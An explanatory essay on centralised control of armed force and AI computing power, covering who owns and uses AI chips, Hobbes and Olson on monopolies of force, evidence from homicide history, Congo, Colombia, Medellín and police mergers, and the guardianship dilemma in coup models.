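# Centralised control of armed force and AI computing power, and its effect on public protection

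## What is being centralised, and who is meant to be protected?

Centralised control means that a few people or institutions decide how everyone else may use something. Most modern states control violence this way. They keep armies and police forces, and they forbid or license private ones. In the 2020s governments, companies and researchers began to debate whether to do something similar with artificial intelligence (AI) by controlling the chips and data centres that the most capable systems depend on. Supporters of both kinds of control usually give safety as their reason, while critics ask whose safety it protects.

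Security forces are the armed forces, police, intelligence services and guards, such as a president's bodyguards, that can use or threaten force on an authority's behalf. Compute means the specialised chips and data centres that train and run AI systems. Answering a chatbot user's question, for example, uses a small share of a data centre's chips for a few seconds.

A controller is a person, company or government able to direct security forces or compute without needing others' consent. Examples include a general who has seized power and commands the troops alone, and a company founder who holds most of the voting shares and can decide alone which customers lose access to the firm's data centres. A prime minister who must win a vote in parliament before sending troops abroad is not a controller, at least for that decision. Such complete control is rare. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme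 AI-driven Power Concentration*, point out that heads of state have historically relied on military leaders, intelligence services and senior officials who could turn on them, and that company leaders have relied on boards and senior executives in much the same way. The degree of control therefore depends on how many people could effectively refuse an order.

Public protection is the safety of the general population from attack, crime, disaster and abuse by its own rulers. It includes air defence over a city, street patrols, flood rescue and courts that can jail a policeman for beating a prisoner. Controller protection is the safety of the controllers and of the assets that keep them in control. It includes armoured cars, palace guards, and the fences and armed patrols around data centres. The two overlap. If a president's murder would set off a civil war, the president's bodyguards protect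 millions of people, and a well-guarded data centre keeps thieves from stealing AI models they could use to do harm. The two also compete, because a soldier guarding the palace cannot also guard the border. The word "security" covers both, so nobody can tell from the size of a security budget how much of it protects the public.

### Few owners, one command, no accountability

People arguing about centralisation often conflate three conditions that can occur separately. The first is concentrated ownership, where a handful of people or firms hold the asset. The second is a single chain of command, where orders from one point reach everyone who has to act on them. The third is a lack of accountability, where nobody outside can find out what the controller did and then punish, overrule or remove them.

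A national police force under a parliament has one chain of command, and its chief can send officers anywhere in the country. But the legislature writes the laws that the police enforce and sets their budget, judges throw out unlawful arrests, and voters can remove the government that appointed the chief. In a country divided among warlords, by contrast, force has many owners and commanders, and none of them answers to the people living under them. In the market for compute, a few companies own most of the chips, but they compete with one another, and each controls only its own facilities.

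The distinction matters because the benefits and the dangers of centralisation have different causes. One command can stop rival armed groups from fighting, or order every large data centre to halt a dangerous project at once. The danger to the public grows when that command answers to no one. But the conditions make each other easier to reach. If a few owners hold most of the world's compute, a government that wants to direct it has only a few boards to persuade or coerce. A faction that wants to escape oversight needs to capture only one post when there is a single command. Stead and Hobbs include a similar sequence in their definition of extreme concentration of power through AI, in which a small group acquires power, uses it to disempower a majority of people, and then entrenches the result so that nobody can contest or reverse it. A police force that parliament can still defund has reached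 the first of these steps at most.

### Four threats

A protector may guard people against outside enemies, such as an invading army or a foreign hacking unit. It may also guard them against violence among the country's own inhabitants, such as murder, gang rule or rebellion. It may guard them against the guards themselves, who can overthrow a government or extort money from drivers at a roadblock, and against the controllers, who can order the guards to fire on a crowd or lock up the opposition.

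A measure that reduces one of these threats can increase another. A larger army deters invaders but also gives its generals the means for a coup, a problem political scientists call the guardianship dilemma. Guards who obey every order pose no threat to the ruler, but they leave the public more exposed to that ruler, because soldiers who refuse to shoot are one of the last obstacles to a massacre. Anyone who claims that a measure makes people safer therefore has to specify from whom. Controllers have their own reasons to keep out invaders, put down rebels and prevent mutinies, but they have much less reason to protect the public from their own abuses, so others have to provide that protection.

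The same four threats apply to compute. Whoever controls the strongest AI has to worry about foreign spies stealing a model, criminals using one and employees copying one, while everyone else has to worry about the controller too. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) discusses theft by hackers and insiders as a reason to regulate how companies develop AI, and lists centralisation of power among the risks of regulating it through compute. It refers to policymakers as "(ideally legitimate) authorities", and their legitimacy matters because the tools it describes for visibility, allocation and enforcement would work equally well for an illegitimate authority.

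### Why anyone can control compute at all

AI development needs data, algorithms and compute. Anyone who has data or algorithms can copy them, but compute requires physical chips, which are hard to hide in large numbers. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, put the power draw of 100,000 Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip, at about 130 megawatts, and cite an estimate that only about 500 data centres worldwide exceed 10 megawatts. Nearly all of that electricity turns into heat, so a big site needs cooling equipment that satellites can see. According to Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, satellite surveillance reliably finds sites above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s. One automatic classifier they cite found every such site in its test but missed all four smaller ones. A cluster of 100 chips fits inside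 a 12-metre container, and its cooling units look like ordinary air conditioning. Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out that a state that worked hard at concealment could also hide a site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips. Public maps are still incomplete. When they wrote, the research group Epoch AI had located facilities holding 15% of the world's frontier AI chips, the kind that train and run the most capable models. By July 2026 its catalogue had grown to more than 60 very large sites, some still under construction, with about 27% of deployed compute, as Liang (2026) reported in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*.

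Suppliers can also withhold chips, governments can forbid their sale, and outsiders can count them, whereas nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them, and they guess that about a million would remain unaccounted for after further work. Counting and withholding are practical because so few firms make the chips. Stead and Hobbs report that Nvidia had 83% of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, and that Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced semiconductors. Three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) produce the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch firm ASML builds the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print their finest circuits. The think tank CNAS (2026) notes that new manufacturing capacity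 takes years to build, and concludes that the chip shortage gives the United States more leverage over who gets chips. However, controlling chips works best against the building of large models, because running a single copy of a finished model takes far less compute. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that compute controls do little about small deployments, especially once a developer has made a model open-weight by publishing its trained parameters.

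### Who owns the compute

Epoch AI estimates that five US companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The estimate converts every chip into Nvidia H100 equivalents by its peak speed on low-precision arithmetic, so one of Google's TPUv7 chips counts as about 2.3 H100s. Real performance varies with the task, so the shares are approximate. Google is the largest owner by a wide margin, with the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, or a quarter of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Stead and Hobbs state that Amazon, Microsoft and Google alone control over two-thirds. That is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's numbers, in which Meta holds roughly a tenth of the total, leaving about 61% for the other four companies combined.

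All these shares will soon be out of date. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling about every nine months.

AI compute is just as concentrated by country, though the figures depend on what is counted. The October 2026 estimate in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs and production records to trace where chips end up. It puts the US share of AI compute since 2022 at 72% and China's at about 10%, including the chips China makes itself. The US share has been rising. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter reporting the same research, gives 60% to 63% a year for 2022 to 2024, about 72% for 2025 and 78% for the first half of 2026.

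If compute is counted by the owner's nationality instead, Chinese companies held just over 5% at the end of 2025. That figure leaves out smuggled chips, which Epoch AI separately estimates at between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents through 2025, with a median of 660,000. The median would be about a third of all the compute in China, enough to explain much of the gap between 5% and 10%. The 5% figure also leaves out capacity that Chinese firms rent in foreign data centres. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts any buyer based in mainland China as Chinese, whether or not it is state-owned.

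Most other countries have little compute of their own. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency, cites an Oxford analysis that found data centres suitable for advanced AI development in only 32 countries. GZERO Media, drawing on Oxford research, counts 87 AI computing hubs under American companies, 39 under Chinese ones and six under European ones. For most of the world's population, then, foreign firms under foreign law control compute, and citizens cannot vote on how Washington or Beijing regulates those firms.

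### Who uses it

The companies that build the strongest AI often don't own the chips they use. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs, and even Google's own laboratory, Google DeepMind, gets only part of Google's fleet, because Google also rents chips to outside customers and runs its other products on them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates chip use by the five largest US developers.

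| Developer | Compute used, December 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Who owns most of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Cloud companies, chiefly Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Its parent, Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Cloud companies, chiefly Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Its parent, Meta |
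| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | Largely its own |

The middle estimates for the five developers add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) assumes that about 16 million were running worldwide at that date, which would give the five developers about 38%. The newsletter itself says only that their share was probably under half, with OpenAI at 10% to 15%. Much of the rest probably goes to smaller developers, open-weight models, and systems that choose advertisements and videos.

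That gap may close. OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in 2025 while the world's tripled. The newsletter gives a simple illustration in which OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the total between them, and their compute keeps growing a third faster than everyone else's. They would then use about 40% after two and a half years and 80% after five. Growth on that scale would need enormous spending, and the newsletter does not present the illustration as a forecast.

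Renting also makes it harder to say who controls computing power. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent the whole of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis with about 300,000 H100-equivalents that xAI had built for itself. Anthropic decides what those chips compute, the landlord can cut the power, and the US government decides which chips may leave the country, so none of them fully controls the site. Compute today therefore has few owners but several competing chains of command, and its controllers answer, to varying degrees, to courts, shareholders and regulators. Proposals for a single government-led AI project, or for several governments to control chips jointly, would create a single command. They would also raise an old question about armies and police, which is when making a few controllers strong and secure makes everyone else safer.

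## Does a monopoly of armed force make the public safer?

In *Leviathan* (1651), the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes made the classic case for letting one authority hold all the weapons. He published it two years after the victors in the English Civil War beheaded the king. Hobbes argued that life without government would be "solitary, poor, nasty, brutish, and short". Nobody would plant a field that somebody else might harvest. People would quarrel over goods and reputation, but above all out of fear, because anyone who suspects a neighbour of planning an attack has a reason to strike first.

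Promises to live in peace would not help, since nobody could punish those who broke them. Hobbes proposed that everyone agree to obey one sovereign, a person or an assembly, with enough force to deter people from breaking the peace. He wanted that power undivided, because a king and a parliament that each commanded soldiers would eventually fight, as England's had. Subjects could not lawfully punish or remove the sovereign, but they kept the right to resist being killed and owed obedience only while the sovereign could protect them.

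Taylor's *Introduction to The Possibility of Cooperation* treats Hobbes's theory as a prisoners' dilemma, in which each person does better by refusing to cooperate whatever the others do, although everyone would be better off if all cooperated. Cooperating here means putting down one's weapons. Taylor adds that the full story is more complicated. One complication is that neighbours who deal with each other for years can reward good behaviour and punish bad, so a small community may keep the peace without a sovereign.

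John Locke objected in 1689 that people who escape polecats and foxes by putting themselves in the power of a lion have not made themselves safe, because a sovereign with all the weapons can do more harm than any neighbour.

In a 1919 lecture, the German sociologist Max Weber defined the state as a community of people that successfully claims a "monopoly of the legitimate use of physical force" within its borders. Most scholars still use this definition. Private guards and boxing clubs may use force, but only as far as the state allows. The definition leaves open whether the state uses its monopoly to protect anyone, so it does not settle the argument between Hobbes and Locke.

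### Why a bandit might protect his victims

Olson (1993) partly answered Locke in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, arguing that even a thief can have good reasons to keep his victims safe. He had been reading about China in the 1920s, when warlords held much of the country. One of them, Feng Yu-hsiang, taxed people heavily and kept much of the money, yet most people in his territory apparently preferred him to the roving bandits he suppressed.

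A roving bandit takes everything he can carry, because whatever he leaves behind will go to the next bandit, so his victims have little reason to produce anything. A bandit who settles down and keeps other thieves out can steal every year, so he does better by taking only part of the harvest so that people have a reason to plant again. He also gains from preventing murder, since the dead pay no taxes. Olson called this ruler a stationary bandit and compared him to a rancher who protects and waters his cattle.

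Olson doubted that large populations had ever made the agreement Hobbes described. In a band of 50 or 100 people, each family gets a noticeable share of the benefits of peace and can see whether the others are doing their part. In a society of a million, a person who helps keep order bears the whole burden of his effort but receives about a millionth of the benefit. Olson therefore thought that governments of large societies usually began with whoever could organise the most violence.

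*The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule* (McGuire and Olson, 1996) models how much a ruler spends on protection. A territory's yearly output, Y, depends on G, the amount spent on protection, and Y'(G) is the extra output from one more unit of spending. A community that pays for its own protection and keeps all the output should spend until the last unit adds exactly what it costs, where Y'(G) = 1. A ruler who keeps a share s of output pays the full cost of each unit but gets only s of the gain, so he stops where s·Y'(G) = 1. If he keeps a third, he stops when the last unit adds three units of output, and forgoes spending that would have added between one and three.

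If output is Y = 20√G, where G is spending, one more unit of spending adds 10/√G to output. The community gains from spending more until this falls to 1, at G = 100. A ruler who keeps half of output gains only 5/√G, which falls to 1 at G = 25, so he spends a quarter as much.

| Who decides | Spending on protection | Output | Ruler's profit after paying for protection | What the people keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
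| Nobody protects | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ruler keeps 10% | 1 | 20 | 1 | 18 |
| Ruler keeps 50% | 25 | 100 | 25 | 50 |
| Ruler keeps 90% | 81 | 180 | 81 | 18 |
| The community itself | 100 | 200 | none | 100 |

Any ruler in the table is better for the people than no protection at all, and none is as good as self-government. The ruler who takes the smallest share protects the people badly because he has so little to gain from what happens in his territory. The people do best under the ruler who takes half. Olson calls a ruler's stake in total output an "encompassing interest", and this is the strongest argument for having one secure ruler over several who each hold a fragment.

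The example leaves out the damage that taxes do to output. In the table, the ruler's profit always rises with his share, so he would want to take nearly everything, and people would apparently keep working for almost nothing. McGuire and Olson let output fall as the tax rate rises. The lecture notes *Public production goods and excess tax burden* cover the harshest case, in which the share of output destroyed equals the tax rate, so a 25% tax destroys a quarter of output. The ruler's best tax rate is then 50%, and he spends about 6 on protection and leaves the people 12.5. A self-governing community that funds its protection through the same tax chooses a rate of 25%, spends about 14 and keeps about 42. Both spend far less than before, but the ruler still spends less than half as much as the community, and his people keep less than a third as much.

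Democracies also contain people who want to tax others for their own benefit. Olson argued that a ruling majority would still choose a lower tax rate than an autocrat, because it earns wages and profits as well as collecting taxes and so loses more when taxes shrink the economy. In his example, the autocrat's best tax rate is one-third and the majority earns a third of national income. At that rate, the last dollar of tax collected shrinks the economy by three dollars. The autocrat breaks even because he loses a dollar of other revenue, while the majority loses that dollar and a dollar of its own earnings. The argument does not apply to small parties or lobbies, which may earn less than 1% of national income and have almost no reason to care what their demands cost everyone else.

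McGuire later qualified the claim that autocrats always provide fewer public goods. *Investment in Public Capital, Distribution, and Governance* (McGuire, 2015) shows that when people can choose to work less, heavy taxation may shrink the economy so much that the autocrat spends more on public goods to make up some of the loss. The model assumes that the ruler stays in power indefinitely at no cost and that the government has no internal conflicts.

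Both assumptions matter for public protection. A ruler who expects to be gone in a year gains by seizing any asset worth more than the tax it would yield before he leaves, and Olson concluded that such a ruler becomes a roving bandit again. Olson therefore thought subjects had good reason to mean it when they said "long live the king". A ruler who has to pay to stay in power may buy bodyguards and informers before street patrols, and may weaken his own army to guard against a coup. The model treats all protection as one quantity, G, so it does not separate protection of the public from protection of the ruler.

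### Rulers who need only a few backers

Selectorate theory, set out in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003) by Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow, distinguishes the selectorate from the winning coalition. The selectorate is everyone with some part in choosing the leader, and the winning coalition is the supporters the leader needs to stay in office. The coalition is roughly half the voters in a democracy but may be a few dozen officers in a military regime.

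Suppose a ruler has $1 billion to spend on staying in power. If he needs 1,000 backers, he can give each of them $1 million, which is worth much more to them than better policing. If he needs 10 million, each would get $100, and most of them would probably prefer safe streets. A ruler therefore provides private favours when his coalition is small and public goods when it is large, whatever his character. The theory also predicts that a small coalition drawn from a large selectorate will be loyal, because a backer who changes sides is unlikely to get a place in the next ruler's circle. The ruler can pay loyal backers less and keep the difference. Officers' villas and bodyguards for ministers are private favours, even though they appear in the security budget.

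The evidence for selectorate theory is weaker than its logic. Kevin Clarke and Randall Stone argued in 2008 that the statistical method had left out democracy's own effect and credited it to coalition size, and that much of the support disappeared once they corrected this. The theory's creators replied with new tests that they said upheld it. Mary Gallagher and Jonathan Hanson objected in 2015 that the concepts fit autocracies poorly, since outsiders can rarely tell who belongs to the winning coalition. *Do Democracies Have Different Public Policies than Nondemocracies?* (Mulligan, Gil and Sala-i-Martin, 2003) compared 142 countries from 1960 to 1990 and did not find the differences in redistribution and economic efficiency that theories of voting predict, which casts some doubt on both selectorate theory and Olson's argument. It did find that democracies were less likely to use policies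 that limit competition for public office. These results are weak evidence on whether elections lead to more protection from criminals, but better evidence that elections restrain what rulers do to their opponents.

### Seven centuries of homicide in Europe

The longest record that bears on Hobbes's claim is of European homicides. The criminologist Manuel Eisner collected several hundred local estimates from coroners' rolls, court files and later national statistics, and published the main results in 2001 and 2003. His averages for England are about 23 homicides a year per 100,000 people in the thirteenth and fourteenth centuries, about 7 in the sixteenth and under 2 in the eighteenth. Rates in the Low Countries, Scandinavia and the German-speaking lands started higher and fell in a similar way. Italy's rate fell much later. It was over 50 in the late Middle Ages and still above 30 in the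 seventeenth century. The rate for Western Europe as a whole has been near 1 for most of the period since 1950.

Medieval homicide figures are rough because clerks lost records and nobody counted the population reliably, but the errors would have to be enormous to produce a twentyfold fall. Better medicine cannot explain most of the fall either, because surgeons could do little for stab wounds until the late nineteenth century, and most of the fall had happened by then.

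Over the same centuries kings disarmed nobles, banned private feuds and sent judges into the provinces. Long before Eisner, the sociologist Norbert Elias argued that this taught people to control their tempers. The timing fits only loosely. English homicide was already low when London got its first professional police force in 1829. Homicide fell early in the Low Countries under decentralised government, while it stayed very high in some Italian states despite their capable bureaucracies. Eisner took this as a sign that coercion alone was not enough, and the historian Randolph Roth, who studied the United States, linked low homicide to people's trust in their government. If that is right, public safety depends on people accepting the monopoly as well as on its strength.

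### Armed groups that govern

Eastern Congo allows a closer look at Olson's bandits because the central government lost control of much of the region in the 1990s and many armed groups replaced it. Sánchez de la Sierra (2018), in *On the Origins of the State*, sent surveyors to 239 villages and their 411 mining sites to reconstruct what each armed group did there each year from 1995 to 2013. He then used two price shocks unrelated to Congolese politics. In 2000, expected demand for Sony's PlayStation 2 pushed the price of coltan, a bulky ore used in electronics, from $90 to $590 a kilogram before it collapsed. After 2006, investors drove up the price of gold, which miners can hide easily.

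When coltan became valuable, armed groups settled at the coltan mines, set up customs posts on the roads out and protected the miners. Gold drew them to the villages where miners spent their earnings, and they sold work permits, collected taxes and held courts there. In both cases, the groups provided protection where money was easiest to collect. The coltan boom led groups to dismantle their courts and tax offices in the villages near coltan mines, because taxing the ore was simpler than governing the people. Their arrival was also violent, and the share of coltan areas that were attacked rose by 65 percentage points in 2000.

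Whether villagers gained depended on who the bandits were. Control by a militia raised a village's welfare index by 0.24 standard deviations, and control by a Congolese army unit raised it by 0.32. The index combines cattle purchases, weddings and migration into the village. Armed groups representing outside interests, such as Rwandan-linked rebels, brought no measurable gain, although in the years when they ran a mine they provided security there 62% of the time, about as often as the militias did. They also carried out 60% of the 931 attacks on villages in the survey. Sánchez de la Sierra attributes the difference in welfare to militias and soldiers caring more about the population. Regional militias accounted for the militia gains, although households regarded them as legitimate in only 20% of cases. The results rely on memories of events up to about 20 years old, and richer villages attract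 more bandits. To separate the effect of the bandits from the effect of the place, he used a 2003 peace deal that made several groups leave, and he found similar patterns.

A later military campaign in the same region supports Olson's point about time horizons. In *Monopoly of Taxation Without a Monopoly of Violence*, Henn, Mugaruka and colleagues studied villages where state soldiers stopped rebels from collecting taxes. The rebels began plundering the people they had taxed. Where the government negotiated instead, the rebels did not turn to plunder, but the deals damaged the state's legitimacy and encouraged new rebel groups to form. A government that breaks a rival's monopoly without replacing it can leave the public in more danger.

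Elected politicians in Colombia had reasons to tolerate armed rivals, although Hobbes and Olson both assume that a ruler who can eliminate such rivals will want to. *The Monopoly of Violence* (Acemoglu, Robinson and Santos, 2013) models an elected government facing paramilitaries, private armies that fought left-wing guerrillas and also killed and displaced civilians. Paramilitaries could deliver votes in the areas they controlled, so a politician whose policies they liked had an incentive to leave them alone. The Colombian data broadly fit the model. Paramilitaries tended to persist where they delivered votes to presidential candidates close to their own views, and the effect was larger where the candidate would otherwise have done badly. Votes in Congress also suggested an exchange of favours. Elections gave these politicians a kind of encompassing interest, based on votes instead of output.

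The city of Medellín has both a functioning state and hundreds of neighbourhood gangs, which settle disputes, collect debts and charge shops for protection. *Gang rule* (Blattman, Duncan and colleagues, 2024) tests whether more policing pushes the gangs out, using a 1987 change to the city's internal borders that left some blocks closer to state security services than nearly identical blocks across the line. Three decades later, the gangs were governing more on the blocks closer to the state, mainly where drug sales promised the most profit. Gang leaders had told the researchers that quiet, loyal neighbourhoods kept the police away from the drug trade, so more policing gave the gangs more reason to keep order.

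The team also ran a trial in 80 neighbourhood sectors, summarised in *Contesting Criminal Gang Governance in Medellin* by the research network J-PAL. The city greatly increased its services in some of the sectors for two years, but Blattman and colleagues reported in the first version of the study that gang rule did not decrease. Two years may be too short to change habits that took decades to form, and better city services are not a crackdown. Both results still undermine the idea that order in a neighbourhood shows the state controls it.

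### Merging police forces

Police mergers in democracies test a milder claim, because the state already has a monopoly of armed force and the reform only reduces the number of commands. Denmark cut its police districts from 54 to 12 in 2007. In 2013 the Netherlands merged 25 regional forces and a national agency into one, and Scotland replaced eight regional forces with Police Scotland. All three governments promised savings and better handling of serious crime, which small forces struggle to investigate.

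The Danish criminologists Lars Holmberg and Flemming Balvig reported in *Centralization in Disguise* (2013) that the reform had promised police closer to citizens but had left many people, especially outside the cities, feeling that the police were further away. The Dutch reorganisation took longer than planned, and a government-appointed review in 2017 accepted the national force but asked it to give local commanders more room. In Scotland the single force made murder squads and other specialists available everywhere, but it also spread one region's habits to the whole country. Officers recorded more than 600,000 stop-and-searches in the first year, in a population of about 5.3 million, and many were based only on the person's supposed consent. Public criticism, which an unaccountable force could have ignored, ended that practice by 2017. In 2015 an officer failed to log a call about a crashed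 car, and its two occupants lay undiscovered for three days. One died at the scene and the other in hospital. Critics blamed the force's centralisation of call handling.

Crime was falling in many rich countries in these years, so before-and-after figures cannot show whether the mergers helped. Germany offers a better comparison, because a reform there closed about 40% of local police stations in one state and left similar towns with theirs. *The place-based effects of police stations on crime* (Blesse and Diegmann, 2022) compared changes in crime between matched towns that lost their stations and towns that kept them. Reported car theft and home burglary rose where stations closed. The paper ruled out changes in police numbers and criminals moving in from elsewhere, and concluded that thieves were less afraid of being caught when they saw fewer police. An earlier draft, *Police reorganization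 and crime* (2018), found no effect on theft as a whole, so the damage was limited to certain crimes. It could be larger than the figures suggest, since people with a longer trip to the station may report less. However, the closures show the effect of having a station further away, and a government could centralise command while keeping its local stations open.

### When the monopolist does the killing

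Twentieth-century governments killed millions of taxpayers, even though taxes give a ruler like Olson's bandit a reason to forbid murder. In *Death by Government* (1994), the political scientist R. J. Rummel estimated that governments had murdered about 170 million people between 1900 and 1987, several times the number who died in battle. He called this democide, the intentional killing of unarmed people by a government, and included deaths in labour camps and in famines he judged deliberate. He argued that governments kill more people the more absolute their power is, and that democracies had killed far fewer of their own citizens.

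Historians have disputed his numbers with good reason. Rummel did no archival work. He collected high and low published estimates and settled on a figure between them, so an exaggerated source could raise the result. Tomislav Dulić showed in 2004 how this had inflated the toll for communist Yugoslavia, where Rummel relied partly on émigré writers. The Soviet Union accounts for about 62 million of his total, including 39 million deaths from forced labour. Soviet archives, which opened as he was finishing, record about 1.6 million deaths in the camps and labour colonies between 1930 and 1953. The true number is higher, because commandants released dying prisoners, but few specialists think it is twenty times higher. His total also changed with his definitions. In 2005 he reclassified China's famine of 1958–62 as democide and added 38 million deaths, and he later added tens of millions more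 for colonial rule, bringing the total to 262 million.

Even after large corrections, Rummel's count of killings by governments remains high. His original count comes to about 1.9 million a year. If three-quarters of those were wrong, the remainder would still be about 480,000 a year, slightly more than the 458,000 homicides that the United Nations estimated for the whole world in 2021, when the population was far larger. But by Rummel's own figures, the Soviet Union, communist China and Nazi Germany were responsible for about 70% of the killings, and most of Nazi Germany's victims lived in countries it had invaded. Most governments with a secure monopoly have never done anything comparable. Their citizens face a lower risk of murder in an ordinary year, but also a small chance of a catastrophe that no gang or warlord could cause.

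A broken monopoly of force can also lead to massacres. In 2003 the political scientist Barbara Harff studied 126 internal wars and regime collapses that began between 1955 and 1997 to find out why 35 of them had led to genocide or mass killing of political opponents. Using six factors, including earlier genocides and the type of regime, she classified 74% of the cases correctly. Upheaval under an autocracy was about three and a half times as likely to end in mass killing as upheaval under a more democratic government. An autocrat facing upheaval commands forces that nobody else can restrain, and he has good reason to worry about their loyalty.

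## Why do rulers who fear their own soldiers protect the public less well?

Unlike Olson's stationary bandit, real dictators face the guardianship dilemma, because soldiers strong enough to protect them can also overthrow them. *The Guardianship Dilemma* (McMahon and Slantchev, 2015) cites a count in which coups made up more than two-thirds of the unconstitutional changes of leader in dictatorships between 1945 and 2002.

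Costa Rica avoided this dilemma by abolishing its army, but few countries could safely do the same given their neighbours. Most rulers who fear a coup accept an army somewhat weaker than the country needs, which makes the ruler safer but leaves people near the border less protected.

### Why a stronger enemy can make a general loyal

McMahon and Slantchev argue that a dangerous neighbour does not necessarily make coups more likely, even though it forces the ruler to build a bigger army, because a general who seizes power also inherits the enemy. Syria had at least eight successful coups between 1950 and 1970, and each new ruler still had to face Israel.

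The model has two players, a ruler and a general. The ruler first picks a general of competence θ from some social group and gives him resources m. The general knows how much he has received and decides whether to stay loyal or attempt a coup. Whoever holds power then has to fight an outside threat of size T, meaning one from outside the government, such as a rebel or foreign army. In the simpler version of the model, both players know T from the start.

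The army's strength, S, is competence θ times resources m, and it beats an opponent of strength X with probability S/(S + X). The ruler's guards have strength 1, so a coup succeeds with probability S/(S + 1). The outside enemy has strength T, so the army beats it with probability S/(S + T). A loyal general who beats the enemy keeps b, the value of his place in the existing order, which lies between 0 and 1. A plotter who wins both fights gets 1, the value of ruling. If he loses either fight, he gets 0, and attempting a coup reduces his payoff by c whatever the outcome.

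Staying loyal is therefore worth b × S/(S + T) to the general, and a coup is worth S/(S + 1) × S/(S + T) − c. He stays loyal when the first amount is at least as large as the second, which rearranges to:

T ≥ (S/c) × [S/(S + 1) − (b + c)]

In words, the general stays loyal if the outside enemy is dangerous enough. A stronger army raises the level of danger needed to keep him loyal, while a more privileged general or a costlier coup lowers it. If the bracket is negative, he stays loyal even with no enemy at all. This is because a strong enemy reduces the value of everything the general might hold afterwards, since he would probably lose it, but does not reduce the cost of the coup.

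The paper's graphs use b = 0.25 and c = 0.30. Suppose the army has a strength of 4. Against a threat of 1, it would win four times in five. Loyalty is then worth 0.20 to the general and a coup 0.34, so the general rebels. Against a threat of 4, the army would win half the time. Loyalty is then worth 0.125 and a coup only 0.10, so the general stays loyal.

The ruler can work this out too, and she sets the army's resources accordingly. Like the paper's graphs, the table uses the same values and assumes a general 16 times as competent as the ruler.

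| Outside threat | Strength she would choose if coups were impossible | Strongest army that stays loyal | Strength she allows | Chance of beating the threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 69% |
| 4 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 4.0 | 50% |

Fear of a coup weakens the defence only against the smaller threat, cutting the army's chance of winning from 75% to 69%. McMahon and Slantchev give the example of Muammar Qaddafi, who faced only moderate outside threats for most of his 42 years ruling Libya and deliberately kept his army weak.

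No coup happens in this version of the model, because the ruler always knows how strong an army she can safely allow. McMahon and Slantchev therefore explain real coups by uncertainty. Generals study the enemy and often know more about it than the ruler does. Suppose only the general knows the size of the threat, T. A ruler who thinks the threat is small allows a strength of 2.2. The army stays loyal, but if the threat is really 4, the army wins only about 35% of the time. A ruler who is sure the threat is large allows a strength of 4. If the threat is really 1, the general rebels, and his coup has an 80% chance of success.

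If that is right, coups should be most common after a long peace, when rulers and generals can disagree most about untested dangers, and least common during wars. Two statistical studies that the paper cites found fewer coups during wars and international crises. This supports the explanation only modestly, because soldiers at the front also have fewer chances to march on the capital.

The March 2012 coup in Mali does not fit the model well, because soldiers overthrew President Amadou Toumani Touré in the middle of a rebellion by Tuareg fighters, when the model predicts they would stay loyal. According to Powell (2017), doubts about the government's commitment to the war had been circulating, and the coup grew spontaneously out of Touré's attempt to calm a mutiny at an army base. Within about ten days, the rebels had captured the three main towns of the north. The model does predict that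 a coup during a war would leave the soldiers worse placed to fight the rebels, but angry soldiers may not consider that risk before they act.

### Soldiers who stand aside

McMahon and Slantchev assume that a general gets nothing if the outside enemy wins. Paine's *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* (2022) argues that this is often wrong when the challengers are the country's own people. An army can betray a ruler without staging a coup by failing to stop an uprising, and a competent army often survives the change of regime intact because the next government also needs soldiers.

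In 2011, Egypt's generals declined to clear the crowds from Cairo's Tahrir Square by force. President Hosni Mubarak resigned after 18 days of protest, and a council of generals took over the government. The army kept its budget and its businesses. A general who expects to keep both after the ruler falls has little reason to fight for him, however dangerous the uprising.

Paine concludes that dictators fear competent armies mainly because good soldiers may not defend them against a revolt, and less because of coups. A ruler gains little from good soldiers who will not defend the regime. A competent army is loyal only when a radical movement threatens everyone in the regime, officers included, so dictators put competence first only in narrow circumstances.

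McMahon and Slantchev reach nearly the opposite conclusion about whom a ruler will appoint. In their model, the ruler always picks the most competent general available and controls him by limiting his resources, because an incompetent general would waste whatever he was given. They tested this on the 27 men, apart from Saddam Hussein, who held Iraq's top military posts in the last two years of its war with Iran. If Saddam had tolerated good generals only while he needed them, we would expect him to have purged them after the war ended in 1988. But 19 of the 27 kept their posts or won promotion over the next two years, and four could not be traced. This is a small test on one dictator, and it cannot show how freely the officers who stayed could act. It does count against the idea that dictators always prefer incompetent officers.

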